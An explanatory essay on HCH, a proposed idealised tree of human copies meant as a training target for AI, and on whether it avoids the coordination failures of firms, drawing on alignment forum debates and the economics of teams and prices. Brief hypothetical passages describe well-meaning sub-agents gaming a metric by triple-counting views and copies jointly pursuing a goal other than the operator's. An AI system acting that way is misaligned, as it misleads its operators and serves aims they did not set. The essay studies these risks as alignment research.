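# Can HCH, a tree of copies of one person, avoid the coordination failures of real organisations?

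## What is HCH, and why is it compared with an organisation?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised way of answering questions. A person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, and every copy has the same help. This produces a tree in which the copy at the top hands parts of the question to copies below, and they do the same with their parts. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what their operators want), proposed HCH as a target for training AI. Nobody could run it with real people, but some proposals for training advanced AI aim to approximate it, and a good approximation would share any faults in the ideal. Critics object that a tree of people who pass work down and answers up looks a lot like a bureaucracy.

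### The definition

Christiano first posted the definition of HCH on 29 January 2016. The reprint on the forum LessWrong, *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), describes a hypothetical human, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. H stands for the person being copied, but could also be a hand-picked team.

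The definition is circular, and readers soon asked where the circle ends. If Hugh passes every question to the machine, each copy does the same and no copy ever works out an answer. A commenter called Vaniver gave the usual reply, that Hugh answers what he can, splits what he can't into smaller questions, and combines the results. Formally, HCH is a function f such that f(q) is Hugh's answer to q when he can consult f. If Hugh just asks the machine q and repeats its reply, the condition reduces to f(q) = f(q), which every answer satisfies. Another commenter, cousin_it, worried about strange solutions, such as an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique value when the chain of questions never ends, and thought that ruling out the bad solutions would take further work.

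Counting the levels removes the ambiguity:

HCH₀(q) = H's answer to q with no help

HCHₙ(q) = H's answer to q when H may put questions to HCHₙ₋₁

A node is one copy of H at work on one question for a limited time.

Suppose the gearbox of H's old car has failed, and H asks HCH₂ whether to repair or replace the car. The top node asks one copy what the old car will cost over the next three years if H repairs it, and another what a replacement would cost over the same period. The first copy asks one copy below it for the price of the gearbox repair and another for the cost of the further repairs such a car tends to need. They reply £900 and £1,500, so the first copy reports £2,400. The second copy asks how much value a £6,000 used car loses in three years and what its repairs will cost. The replies are £2,500 and £500, so the second copy reports £3,000. The top node compares the two totals and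 answers "repair it".

Each of the seven nodes did something easy. But suppose the copy who priced the gearbox also learned that the part takes two months to arrive. Because the subquestion was about price, that copy may not mention the delay, or the copy above may not pass it on. The top node would then recommend the repair without knowing that H will have no car until spring.

With two subquestions per node, a tree of depth n has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 nodes. That makes 2,047 nodes at depth 10 and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ at depth 100. Elapsed time grows only with depth, provided that each node sends out its subquestions together. If every node does an hour's work in all, depth 10 takes at most 11 hours and depth 100 at most 101 hours, a little over four days. (When one subquestion depends on the answer to another, the waiting adds up much faster. The ideal version stops the clock for a node while it waits.)

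cousin_it asked what an HCH tree could do with ten levels, ten subquestions per node and a day's thought for each person. That tree would have about 1.1 billion nodes and do about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it was "in the ballpark" of getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if nodes could also refer to stored material, and added that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus.

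### What the tree is for

If an AI system imitates a person whom its operators trust, they have some reason to trust the system, but it can do only what that person can do. HCH is an attempt to keep the trust and remove the limit. Every step is still something that H would do, but the whole tree may reach answers that H could never reach alone. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) argues that because the tree consists entirely of humans, and the designers control what those humans do, all of the system's problem-solving power should come from the humans and none from some uncontrolled process among the messages. He adds that the people in the tree might still carry out a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose.

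Christiano also had a more philosophical use in mind for HCH, which he called the best way he then knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment". In an earlier definition of his, quoted in *Epistemology of HCH*, a person spends a few days on a question with all the normal tools and an oracle that immediately answers any other question with that person's considered judgment about it. HCH can thus be read as a stand-in for one person who thinks for a very long time. For example, someone choosing where to live could inspect every street of every town if they had centuries, and many copies of that person could do the same by inspecting one street each and sending their verdicts up the tree.

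This reading is an intuition about what HCH might achieve, but it is a poor description of how HCH works. Each copy in the tree thinks for only an hour, and whatever it understood but did not write down is then lost. A person who spends ten years on a problem keeps that understanding. HCH can therefore match that person only if the problem splits into pieces that each fit into an hour, as searching for a street does but learning calculus may not. Nobody can check the match directly because, as *Epistemology of HCH* points out, there are no considered judgments "in the wild" to compare with HCH's answers.

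### Weak HCH, strong HCH and iterated amplification

In the version described so far, called weak HCH, nodes can only ask subquestions and answer them. As a result, Vaniver noted, a tree working on a mathematical conjecture might prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches. In strong HCH, nodes can also exchange messages and refer to stored information. One branch could prove the lemma and the others could look it up, and the copy who priced the gearbox could ask the top node whether a delay matters. Christiano later used "HCH" on its own to mean the strong version. Strong HCH looks more like an organisation because it has messages and shared records as well as a hierarchy.

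HCH is only a definition. The training scheme meant to approximate it is iterated amplification, which *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes and tests on toy problems. The model starts by answering at random. The human answers some easy questions unaided, and the model learns to copy those answers. The human then takes slightly harder questions, splits them into pieces the model can handle, and combines the results. The model learns to produce the combined answer in one step, and the process repeats with harder questions. OpenAI wrote that, if this works, the result is a fully automated system that can do highly composite tasks without ever having had a direct training signal for them.

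*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* has a compact formula for the loop:

Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

Here Amplify(H, Aₙ) is the human working with many copies of the current model, and Distil trains a faster model to do what that group does. The amplification step is the same as the step from HCHₙ to HCHₙ₊₁. If A₀ were a perfect imitation of H working alone and distillation lost nothing, Aₙ would be HCHₙ, and a hundred rounds of training would produce a model that does the work of a tree of 10³⁰ people.

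Hubinger notes that training reaches HCH only in the limit of infinite data, model size and training time, so any real model is an approximation. The finished model also contains no tree. Christiano and colleagues say that training discards the hierarchy, and they expect the model to solve problems in its own way, perhaps taking in a problem whole where the human had to split it. A proof that HCH wastes effort would therefore not show that the trained model does. But the model still learns from the tree's answers, so it will learn bad answers if the tree gives them.

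### An office, and what can go wrong in it

Christiano and colleagues likened coordinating several copies of a model to organising a team before critics took up the comparison. In their example, a city has to judge a design for a transit system. Some copies estimate costs, others look at how well the design serves different groups, and a human weighs the results. They think copies are easier to organise than colleagues because the copies need not all work at once, the collaboration need not be efficient, and there are no incentives, politics or conflicting preferences to manage. They also count it in the scheme's favour that human organisations often do much better than individuals despite these handicaps.

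Suppose a furniture firm delivers a fifth of its orders late, and the director asks the staff to reduce that share. The sales staff know that half the customers would happily wait another week, and the warehouse staff know that they can't keep up on Tuesdays. Together they know enough to fix most of the problem, but nobody combines the two facts, so deliveries are still late. This is a coordination failure, in which a group does worse than its members could have done with the knowledge and effort available to them.

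Later the firm buys a scheduling program and hires another driver, and late deliveries fall by half, in a season when orders also happen to be low. Credit assignment means working out how much each contribution helped or harmed a joint result, and here it would be hard even for an honest person. The manager who bought the program suspects that the quiet season caused most of the fall, but he credits the program in his report because his bonus depends on it. Economists call this a principal-agent conflict, in which the principal (here the director) relies on an agent (the manager) who knows more than she does and wants something different.

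If the whole staff were copies of the director, the manager's motive would disappear. But the copy in sales still wouldn't know about Tuesdays, and the cause of the improvement would be just as unclear. The two sides disagree about which of these problems does most of the damage in real organisations.

### The dispute

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the critics' case in an August 2022 post that he called a one-sided rant and did not fully endorse. He renamed HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". He argued that most real bureaucrats are decent people who honestly try to help, yet their organisations are incompetent anyway. This was his answer to the defence he expected, that HCH differs from real bureaucracies because everyone in it is just trying to help. He blamed the incompetence on selection pressures that operate whatever people intend, and on a shortage of coordination and good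 interfaces. An interface here is whatever translates between two parties' views of a problem.

The computer scientist Wei Dai objected that Wentworth was applying intuitions about existing institutions to HCH, which differs greatly from them because its nodes share one set of values and their labour is free and unlimited. He argued that economic models of why organisations waste effort depend on people having different interests. Dai called himself pretty sceptical of HCH, but he thought Wentworth had been too confident, or had at least not explained himself. He asked again why "alignment + infinite free labor" is still not enough to overcome the problems of actual human organisations, a question he thought was going unanswered.

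To answer that question, a critic has to identify a failure of real organisations that would persist if everyone wanted the same thing and that more labour would not fix. Examples of bad bureaucracies are not enough, because they nearly always involve all the possible causes at once.

The claim that HCH would fail like a bureaucracy can mean that it would waste work, that it couldn't solve the problem, or that its answers would do harm, and people switch between these meanings. Hubinger draws a similar distinction by asking separately whether HCH is aligned, whether it is capable enough, and whether a developer could afford to train towards it.

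Inefficiency is the easiest objection to believe, but it does the least damage to the ideal version of HCH, where labour is free and it doesn't matter if a thousand nodes prove the same lemma. Training can also tolerate considerable waste. Christiano and colleagues think that ten agents who together do 10% better than one already provide a useful signal. Waste matters more when resources are limited. Hubinger's test is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could do the training without losing that lead.

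Incapability is more serious, since it would mean that for some problems no tree is large enough. Hubinger says this depends on whether H can always break a task that is too hard into easier ones. If some problems need a flash of insight that no arrangement of people can reproduce, HCH will not solve them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, raised a related doubt in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He did not see how a mass of "little not-so-bright agents" could add up to powerful understanding, unless they were in effect running the code of an advanced AI that they did not themselves understand. Such a tree might be very capable, but we would lose the original reason for trusting it, which was that every step is done by people who understand their work.

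The argument that HCH could cause harm does not assume that any node is stupid or malicious. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives an example in which well-meaning agents work for an operator who wants more revenue for YouTube. One group of agents proposes more views as a subgoal, and another group, which is competent but doesn't know what the views are for, pursues that subgoal by counting each view three times. Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in the same exchange that misalignment does not appear by magic but comes from specific optimisation pressures, which he hoped to avoid introducing when he combined weak agents. How to do that robustly remained an open question in the FAQ.

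Free labour helps with some of this. The FAQ proposes combining agents who are right, say, 80% of the time into a group that is right almost always. A majority of eleven such agents is right about 98.8% of the time if they make their mistakes independently. But eleven copies of one person, given the same question in the same words, may well all make the same mistake.

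## Why might copies of one person avoid the failures of firms?

Dai said HCH differs from real institutions in two ways, because the copies share one set of values and their labour is free. He accepted that most real people consciously try to help, but thought their interests still differ. A firm may tolerate mistakes in its invoices because another checker would cost £40,000 a year, whereas HCH can add another copy to check them for free. Dai asked whether coordination is still scarce if "coordinators" are cheap to add.

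Wentworth replied that the first difference was mostly irrelevant in practice. He gave the second more weight but doubted that it was decisive. He argued that if extra coordinators kept being useful, organisations would keep hiring them until they took up the largest share of the budget, but most organisations spend far less on them. But he also suggested that managers, who do most of the coordinating and decide whom to hire, may hire too few coordinators because they want to avoid competition for influence.

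That counterargument depends on the first difference, because a manager who keeps out useful colleagues to protect his position acts on an interest that the rest of the firm doesn't share. If many managers do this, the small number of coordinators in real firms is poor evidence about how many a tree of copies could use.

### Dai's argument from economics

Dai's belief that different interests matter came mostly from the theory of the firm, which studies why people work in companies under managers when they could trade with each other as independent contractors. Theories in this field now rest mostly on game theory and assume that people have different interests. If the people in these models had the same interests instead, Dai argued, all or most of the "transaction costs" (roughly, the costs of making and enforcing deals) would disappear. It would then be hard to explain why large hierarchical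 firms exist or why monopolies do harm.

Suppose a lamp costs £5 to make, and a monopolist charges £10 because that price earns the most profit. A customer who would have paid £8 doesn't buy one, so the £3 of value the sale would have created is lost. Economists call this deadweight loss. If the monopolist and the customer both wanted the largest total gain, the sale would go ahead and the price would hardly matter.

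Ordinary haggling can fail in a similar way. A seller who would accept £5 says he needs £9, a buyer who would pay £8 says she can afford only £4, and they give up. Dai made the same point about bargaining inside organisations. When people have different aims and private information, each has a reason to distort the price, and some trades that would benefit both never happen.

Dai accepted that the economists might be wrong, but he wanted an argument before giving that possibility more than a small weight. Another way to test his claim is to check whether their theories depend on conflict as much as he thought.

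### Costs that come from ignorance

The theory of the firm goes back to Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Economists of the time said that prices coordinate the economy without central control. Coase observed that this doesn't describe the inside of a company, where a worker changes departments because his employer orders him to. He asked why firms plan their work this way if prices can coordinate it. He thought the main reason could not be that some people enjoy giving orders, because those people would have to pay for the power, whereas firms pay most managers to direct.

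His own answer was that using prices has a cost. The most obvious cost is finding out what the prices are. A builder who needs a crane next Tuesday has to find out who has one and what they would charge, which takes effort even if every crane owner is honest and helpful. Specialists can sell the information, which reduces the cost but doesn't remove it. A second cost is negotiating a separate contract for every exchange. Copies of one person could skip the haggling, but they would still have to work out what they need and explain it to each other.

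Coase's next reason is the most awkward one for Dai. Suppose a buyer wants a long-term contract for someone's services but can't predict what he will need in a year. The contract then states only the limits of what the supplier must do, and the buyer fills in the details later. Coase says a firm may result when the buyer directs the work in this way. He adds that the supplier may not care which of several tasks he does. One person can therefore direct another simply because nobody can foresee what will be needed, even if they have no conflict over the work. Copies with a common aim would need no contract, but one of them would still have to find out later what needs doing and tell the others.

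Coase thought it improbable that firms would emerge without uncertainty. The economist Frank Knight had earlier imagined an economy in which everyone has perfect knowledge, and concluded that nobody there would need responsible managers. Coase disagreed with much of Knight's theory, but both thought firms depended on ignorance. In theory, then, removing ignorance can make firms disappear even if everyone stays as selfish as before. So Dai's thought experiment, in which the existence of firms becomes puzzling once conflict is removed, does not show that conflict is the only reason they exist.

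HCH resembles a single enormous firm, so Coase's account of what limits the size of firms is also relevant. If firms save costs, he asked, why doesn't one big firm produce everything? He gave three possible reasons:

- The cost of organising each further transaction may rise as the firm grows.
- The person in charge may fail to put resources where they are worth most.
- A large firm may have to pay more for labour and other inputs, for instance because people would rather run small businesses of their own.

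Only the last of these depends on what people want for themselves. Coase expected losses through mistakes to grow as a firm's activities became more spread out and more varied, and as prices became more likely to change. Distance matters little for a tree of copies, but variety would be a problem. A tree that plans a transit system has to deal with tunnels, timetables and tax law, and H may understand only one of them.

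HCH also lacks a safeguard that Coase's firms have. An entrepreneur has to organise work more cheaply than the market would, because the people he deals with can always go back to the open market, and a badly run firm loses business. A branch of an HCH tree faces no such pressure unless H has arranged for another branch to compete with it or check it.

How strongly Coase's work counts against Dai depends partly on the definition of "transaction costs". The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Ronald Coase* (2023) gives two. Coase's own is the cost of using the price system. A more general one, from the economist Douglas Allen, is the cost of establishing and maintaining property rights. Dai is close to right on Allen's definition, because people who agree about how to use a thing don't need to defend it from each other. On Coase's definition, copies avoid haggling but still have to search for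 information.

Dai could reply that searching and explaining are labour, and labour in HCH is free. That may be a good reply for the builder's crane, where more people on the telephone would find one sooner. It is weaker for the mistakes of a manager who doesn't know that he is making them. (Later economists also built models of teams whose members want the same outcome but know different things, and some losses remain in those models as well.)

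### Teams that share their output

Dai's claim fits the economics of the 1970s and 1980s much better than it fits Coase. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz's *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972) starts from the difficulty of measuring each person's contribution. In their example, two men together lift heavy cargo into trucks. Anyone can see how much they load in a day, but not how hard each man lifted. Either man can ease off and bear only part of the resulting loss. Alchian and Demsetz proposed that this is why firms have bosses. One person specialises in watching the others, and he has a reason to watch carefully because he keeps whatever is left after paying them.

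If both men wanted the trucks loaded, neither would ease off and nobody would need to watch for it. They might still want to know who lifts better, but to decide who should drive rather than to catch anyone easing off.

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) made the problem exact. "Moral hazard" is the temptation to take less care or make less effort when someone else bears the cost. Suppose that twenty people share their output equally and that output is the sum of their efforts. An effort of e costs the person who makes it e²/2, so each further bit of effort is harder than the last. A self-interested member wants to maximise

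(total output)/20 − e²/2

If he works a little harder, he bears all the extra cost but receives only a twentieth of the extra output. He therefore stops at e = 1/20. When all twenty do this, the team produces 1 in total at a cost of 20 × (1/20)²/2 = 0.025, so the surplus (output minus the cost of effort) is 0.975.

Now suppose that every member wants to maximise the whole team's surplus. Each one counts all the extra output he creates, so he raises his effort to e = 1. The team produces 20, and subtracting 10 for the members' effort leaves a surplus of 10. The first team, whose members were self-interested, got less than 10% of that surplus.

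Selfish members can't solve this by promising to work hard, because each gains by breaking the promise. If all twenty choose e = 1, each ends up with 0.5 after costs. A member who secretly drops back to 1/20 still receives a twentieth of the total output of 19.05, has almost no costs, and ends up with about 0.95. The other nineteen lose about 0.9 between them. Every member can work this out, so they have little reason to trust each other's promises.

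The gap between the selfish team and the team with a common aim grows with size. With n members, the selfish team creates a surplus of 1 − 1/(2n), which stays below 1 however large the team gets, while the team with a common aim creates n/2. A thousand selfish members create 0.9995, only about 2.5% more than twenty do, while a thousand with a common aim create 500. So in this model Dai's second difference adds very little without his first, because extra people add almost nothing when each of them has less reason to work.

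Dividing the output unequally would not solve the problem. *Moral hazard in teams*, Border's lecture notes on the model, attributes it to two constraints. Pay can depend only on the team's total output, because nothing else can be observed, and the members' shares must add up to exactly that output. But a selfish member will make the right effort only if his own pay rises by £1 whenever output rises by £1. For all twenty to face that incentive, the team would have to pay out £20 for every extra £1 it produced.

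Notes on Holmström's *The Firm as a Subeconomy* (1999) describe two ways to stop team members from shirking. One is monitoring, as in Alchian and Demsetz. The other, which Holmström proposed in 1982, is to pay members less than the team produces when output is too low. In the example, each member would receive 1 if output reached 20 and would lose a full unit for every unit by which it fell short. This is enough to keep everyone working, because if one person dropped to e = 1/20, output would be 19.05 and each of the twenty would receive only 0.05.

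But this leaves 18.05 of the team's output that no member may keep. The members would be tempted to share it anyway, so the threat is believable only if the money goes to an outsider. The outsider could then make a large profit by bribing one member with 0.5 to be lazy. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, reports that the scheme also does not generally work when members dislike risk. He instead considers a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when the result is poor.

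Copies who all wanted the largest surplus would need no bribable outsider and no massacres. They could also do without much of the competition that firms arrange among their staff, such as a prize for the best salesperson. Holmström (1981), the working-paper version of his article, concluded that competition among agents is useful only for extracting information, and that "competition per se is worthless". The prize helps an employer tell a lazy salesperson from one with a bad territory, and an employer who already knew that everybody was doing their best would have less need for that information.

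This is good support for Dai, but only for one kind of failure. The members of Holmström's team know exactly what they should do, and the only open question is whether they will do it. Nobody misunderstands a task or has to split one. Holmström built the model to study incentives, so once the members share an aim, nothing in it can go wrong. The figures of 0.975 and 10 show that conflict can be ruinous, but not how much of the trouble in a real ministry comes from conflict and how much comes from confusion.

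### What the copies have in common

The example also assumed that members "want to maximise the surplus of the whole team", and copies of one person do not automatically want that. Joe Collman, who discussed HCH with Wentworth in another thread, described the copies as sharing all their *non-selfish* values, so to the extent that they are trying to achieve something in the world, they are all trying to achieve the same thing. If H wants malaria eradicated, every copy wants that same outcome, but if H wants an easy afternoon, each copy wants one for itself.

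Collman thought much of the friction and infighting in growing bureaucracies comes from differences in values, assumptions and incentives. He expected that copies in strong HCH could adopt whatever structure suited them. He saw a risk that H's own values might conflict with each other. A person who cares about both cost and safety can weigh them together, but a copy who has spent an hour on costs may have different priorities from one who has spent an hour on accidents. Collman thought choosing the right H might avoid this.

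He also saw a risk in the shared values, because HCH will answer the question only if H wants to answer it. In a company, an employee who would rather pursue a private project has to work with colleagues who have other aims. In HCH, if H comes to think that some other goal matters more than the question, all the copies may think so too, and they will cooperate very well in pursuing it. Agreement among the copies therefore helps the operator only when H wants what the operator wants.

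Wentworth cited the well-meaning staff of real bureaucracies to Collman as well, and said that sharing some non-selfish values would not be enough to repair such organisations. He based this claim about how much damage selfishness does in practice largely on his own experience of organisations that were trying to grow. The economic models can't refute it, because economists chose to assume in them that people are selfish.

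### Office politics and outside rules

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah agreed with Dai that comparisons with real bureaucracies are misleading, and he gave four reasons for being more hopeful than Wentworth. Two are that copies can easily learn a working procedure and that the tree can become very large. The other two are that typical staff do not share their bureaucracy's goals and that the outside world imposes rules on large organisations.

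Wentworth asked why the first of these, the poor alignment of typical staff, would be any different for simulated humans or for AI systems that imitate humans. If ordinary people drift away from the official goal, a faithful imitation should too. Shah answered that he had in mind an AI system with roughly human competence that is just trying to do the task, without humans' other desires, rather than a complete simulated person living in a realistic environment. Developers might train it to imitate people doing the task, or train it with rewards based on human preferences.

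This answer changes the subject somewhat, because HCH is defined as copies of H, who has a full set of human wants. Shah's agents would have fewer reasons for office politics than H does, but only if training has removed those reasons, and he granted that producing such an agent may be the hard part.

His second answer applies to HCH itself. Even if the agents had human desires, they would be identical, and he expected identical agents to have less politics. This is plausible for the many disputes that start with a difference between people. Salespeople and engineers, for example, often quarrel because they have different careers to protect and different ideas of good work. Two copies of H would start with neither difference, but they may develop similar ones within the hour, since one is responsible for the sales question and the other for the engineering question, and both would like to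 be right.

Shah felt that a group of copies of himself, given time to practise a procedure, would do far better than he would alone. Wentworth also expected a small team of his own copies to do much better than he could alone, although he doubted that they would want many more copies. But he distrusted such intuitions. He wrote that most people probably believe an organisation made of copies of themselves would avoid the usual failures, and that most of them are probably wrong, because existing bureaucracies consist largely of people much like them.

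People pay attention to large or powerful organisations and force rules on them, while individuals and small teams can ignore many of the same rules. Shah gave the example of start-ups, which can get away with doing illegal things. A public hospital, by contrast, may need three signatures to buy a printer because a newspaper once reported on a wasteful purchase. Outside pressure caused that requirement, though it looks like a fault of bureaucracy. Shah presumed that nobody would impose such rules on a tree of AI copies.

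Coase noted in 1937 that outside rules affect organisations. A sales tax falls on transactions between firms but not on the same transactions inside one firm, so it encourages firms to grow. But he did not believe that taxes and quotas had brought firms into existence. Similarly, outside rules may explain only part of what is wrong with the hospital, and nobody in the exchange estimated how large that part is.

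Another commenter doubted that copies would escape rules. Developers may require an AI system to show its reasoning at each step, so that people can judge its methods as well as its conclusions, and this could slow the system down as paperwork slows a hospital. Shah thought this was possible but mostly disagreed that developers would impose foolish rules the way the public does on bureaucracies. He argued that the public isn't paying much attention, whereas developers would think hard about their feedback. He was less sure whether requiring transparent reasoning might itself be a foolish rule.

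### Emulated workers

Several years before Christiano defined HCH, writers on the future of AI considered what copies of one person would do together. They were thinking of emulations, computer simulations of particular people's brains detailed enough to behave as those people would. Owners could copy an emulation as cheaply as any other software.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. An ordinary worker won't agree to be deleted when a project ends, but a copy might if it cared enough about the copies that would continue. Groups of such copies could coordinate far better than ordinary firms. Shulman thought this might make global coordination problems easier to solve, but might also increase the risk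 of emulations overriding human values.

Shulman argued that groups of copies whose members would gladly die for one another would do better than groups without this extreme loyalty, and would become more common through selection. He did not assume that every copied person would have it. HCH has no such selection process. Its designers choose one H and copy that person everywhere, so they would have to choose someone who already had this loyalty.

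The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), described an economy of emulations, which he called ems. Copies of one person form a clan. Hanson expected clan members to trust each other more than they trust other ems, and clans to take on some of the work that families and firms do now. He also described "spurs", copies made for a short task that then end or retire. A spur is quite similar to a node in HCH.

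Hanson needs less loyalty than Shulman does, since greater trust within a clan is enough for most of his predictions. But he assumes very strong selection. In his economy, most ems are copies of a small number of exceptionally productive people, who beat billions of others for the work. To apply his picture to HCH, we would have to assume that the designers can choose H about as well as a competitive labour market could, and that they would choose partly for the ability to work with copies of oneself. Neither Hanson nor Shulman had any copies to observe, so both relied on economic and evolutionary reasoning.

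Long-lived emulations of one person may develop different aims after years of separate experiences. HCH avoids this difficulty because every node starts from the same H and works for perhaps an hour, which leaves it little time to develop ambitions of its own.

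## Is credit assignment still hard when everyone wants the same thing?

Wentworth had read about the theory of the firm too, but he drew a different lesson, that the difficulty of credit assignment is a major limit on what organisations can do. Economists usually treat credit as a matter of incentives, because a firm has to know who did what before it can reward them. Wentworth granted that people who share a goal would not, in theory, need such rewards. But he thought credit also carries information, which matters at least as much in real groups. A team that doesn't know why last year's product sold well can't decide what to keep, even if all its members want the same thing.

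Wentworth gave prices as an example. Prices give people a reason to economise, but people can also use them to judge how scarce something is, so he expected prices to be useful even in a group with a single goal. Dai replied that everyone in existing institutions has an incentive to claim too much credit, which must be a big part of the problem. He accepted that credit might still be hard to assign without that incentive, but asked how Wentworth could learn this from human institutions. If some theory or model predicted the problem for HCH, Dai said, Wentworth should talk about that instead.

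### A price among honest people

Suppose a team has a job that any of its 19 members could do. The job would take time away from a member's other work, and the resulting loss to the team is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Each member knows only the loss that would result if they did the job themselves. They are all honest, and they all want to keep the team's total loss as low as possible.

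If the coordinator picks someone at random, the job costs 0.5 on average. If every member writes down their cost and the coordinator picks the lowest, it costs 1/(19 + 1) = 0.05 on average. Nineteen short messages therefore save 90% of the cost, even though nobody wants to mislead anyone. Each number works as a price because it already reflects details the coordinator doesn't need to know, such as that one member has a deadline on Friday and another is waiting for a delivery.

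If the members instead care only about themselves and get nothing for doing the job, they all write down 1. The coordinator then learns nothing, and the average cost returns to 0.5.

The team could instead pay the member who asks for least. A member who asks for exactly their own cost gains nothing, so everyone asks for more. If they all expect the others to reason in the same way, the best request for a member with cost c is

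c + (1 − c)/19

The member with the lowest cost still makes the lowest request, so the job still goes to the right person. The average payment is 0.10, which is 0.05 above cost, but the extra only moves money from the team's budget to one of its members. The harm is that inflated requests can lead the team to reject a job worth doing. If a member whose cost is 0.05 asks for 0.10 and the job is worth only 0.08, the team drops it and loses a gain of 0.03.

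So self-interest can make things much worse in this example, but honest members still have to exchange information. It is less clear that HCH has the same problem. In an organisation it matters who gets a task, because colleagues have different skills and other work to do. Fresh copies of H are identical and idle, so any of them can take a subquestion. But the nodes near the top still have limited time. If ten branches each have a page of findings and the top node can read only three, someone has to decide which pages matter most. Each branch would answer honestly, but a copy who has seen only one branch may not know how its page compares with the others.

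### Did economists overlook this?

Wentworth wrote that economists explain why prices exist by assuming people have different goals, even though prices don't seem to require different goals. He thought this was a gap in economic theory. Another commenter replied that economists of the Austrian school had long described prices as a kind of distributed computation. Wentworth agreed that economists talk about this, but said he didn't usually see it in their mathematics. He knew of no result showing that a system would end up using such prices internally.

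There is more mathematics on this than he suggested. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices summarise local knowledge too vast to send to a central planner. Other economists later turned his argument into theorems, as Nisan and Segal (2006) recount in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*. They showed that, under the standard assumptions about markets, using prices to confirm that an allocation is efficient takes less communication than any other method in a broad class.

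The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner also developed a theory of groups without conflict. Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. HCH nearly fits this definition. Theodore Groves noted that standard team models have no incentive problem because their members have no conflict of interest. Any loss in these models must therefore come from something else.

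In *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, Groves and Radner (1972) worked out how useful prices are to such a team. In their model, several factories need the same scarce material. Each factory manager knows his own factory and chooses how to run it, while a resource manager knows how much material there is and shares it out. All the managers want the highest total output. Groves and Radner suggest imagining them as computers that an engineer has programmed for the good of the whole system, which makes it clear that none of them has an incentive to cheat.

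They compared four arrangements:

- Nobody communicates.
- The resource manager announces a price, and each factory replies with the amount of material it would want at that price.
- The resource manager tells the factories how much material there is, and they tell him everything they know about their own production.
- Everyone knows everything.

One exchange of prices and requests worked exactly as well as sending the resource manager complete information about every factory. It worked slightly less well than giving everyone complete information, because each factory manager has to decide how to run his factory without knowing what the others have requested. But in a large team the others' requests tend to average out, so he can predict his share quite well. As the number of factories grows, the percentage loss falls towards zero.

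This supports Wentworth's view that prices help people who share a goal, an idea economists had modelled mathematically fifty years before he wrote. It also gives Dai some reason for optimism, since honest members can get nearly all the benefit from one simple exchange. But the model makes the problem easy in some ways. Output follows a quadratic formula, and the team's output is a weighted sum of what the factories produce, so nobody has to work out each factory's contribution to a joint result.

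Groves and Radner also found that the best decisions for the team do not maximise each factory's profit at any common price. The managers should use the price as information about scarcity, but they shouldn't behave like owners of separate businesses.

### How much do honest people have to tell each other?

Nisan and Segal came closer to the result that Wentworth said he didn't know of. Suppose two groups in a firm want to use the only laboratory next week, and it is worth 7 to the first group and 4 to the second. The coordinator can decide after learning only that it is worth at least 5 to the first group and at most 5 to the second. But any conversation that establishes who should have the laboratory must also establish some dividing number like this 5, which is a price at which the first group would take the laboratory and the second would not.

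Nisan and Segal proved a general version of this. Any communication that finds the most valuable allocation must also reveal prices that support it. They stress that this holds even if everyone is truthful, so the need to discover prices has nothing to do with incentives. Segal has written that the result formalises Hayek's insight. The result implies that somebody who read all the team's messages could work out the prices from them, but not that the team must run an internal market.

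These prices may have to cover combinations of things, because a group may want a microscope only if it also gets the technician. Nisan and Segal showed that in the worst case, honest people must communicate at least as much as it would take to list one person's value for every combination. With 30 items, that list has 2³⁰ − 1 values, which is more than a billion.

Even an approximate division can require exponential communication if it must be guaranteed to beat giving everything to whoever values the whole collection most. But if the team is dividing identical items, the number of bits needed for a nearly optimal division grows only with the logarithm of the number of items.

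HCH could handle the 30 items quite well. There are 2³⁰ ways to divide them between two groups. A tree with two subquestions per node and a depth of 30 has a bottom node for each possible division. That node works out what its division is worth to both groups, and every node above it passes on the better of the two answers it receives. Nobody reads more than two reports, and with an hour per node the process takes at most 31 hours. Free labour here removes a difficulty that a firm could not overcome. However, this assumes that each bottom node can determine its division's value. Nisan and Segal assume that people already know their own values, but copies of H would have to work them out.

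We can also separate the communication that honest people need from the extra communication that self-interest requires. Fadel and Segal (2009), in *The communication cost of selfishness*, describe an expert who knows how to achieve many possible goals and a manager who has one of them. If the expert is honest, the manager can state the goal and ask how to achieve it. A selfish expert who knew the goal would give advice that suited her, so the manager has to keep the goal secret and make her reveal almost everything she knows.

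For instance, suppose there are 1,024 possible goals and the expert knows a yes-or-no answer for each. An honest pair needs 10 bits to identify the goal and one bit for the answer, while a selfish expert may have to reveal close to 1,024 bits. Copies of H would need only the 11 bits. They could also explain why they were asking, which might have prompted the copy who priced the gearbox to mention the two-month delay. But Fadel and Segal found that self-interest adds little communication when the aim is an efficient allocation, as in the laboratory example, so copies would still need most of the communication in such cases.

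Dai was therefore right that conflict can make coordination much harder, but his claim that economic models of inefficiency all depend on conflict was too broad. His mistake is understandable, because for more than a decade principal-agent models dominated the study of organisations and economists made little use of team theory. Green, an economist at Harvard, supports a narrower version of the claim. He notes that when everyone in an organisation has common values, those who gather information have no incentive to distort it.

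### Sharing the credit for a joint result

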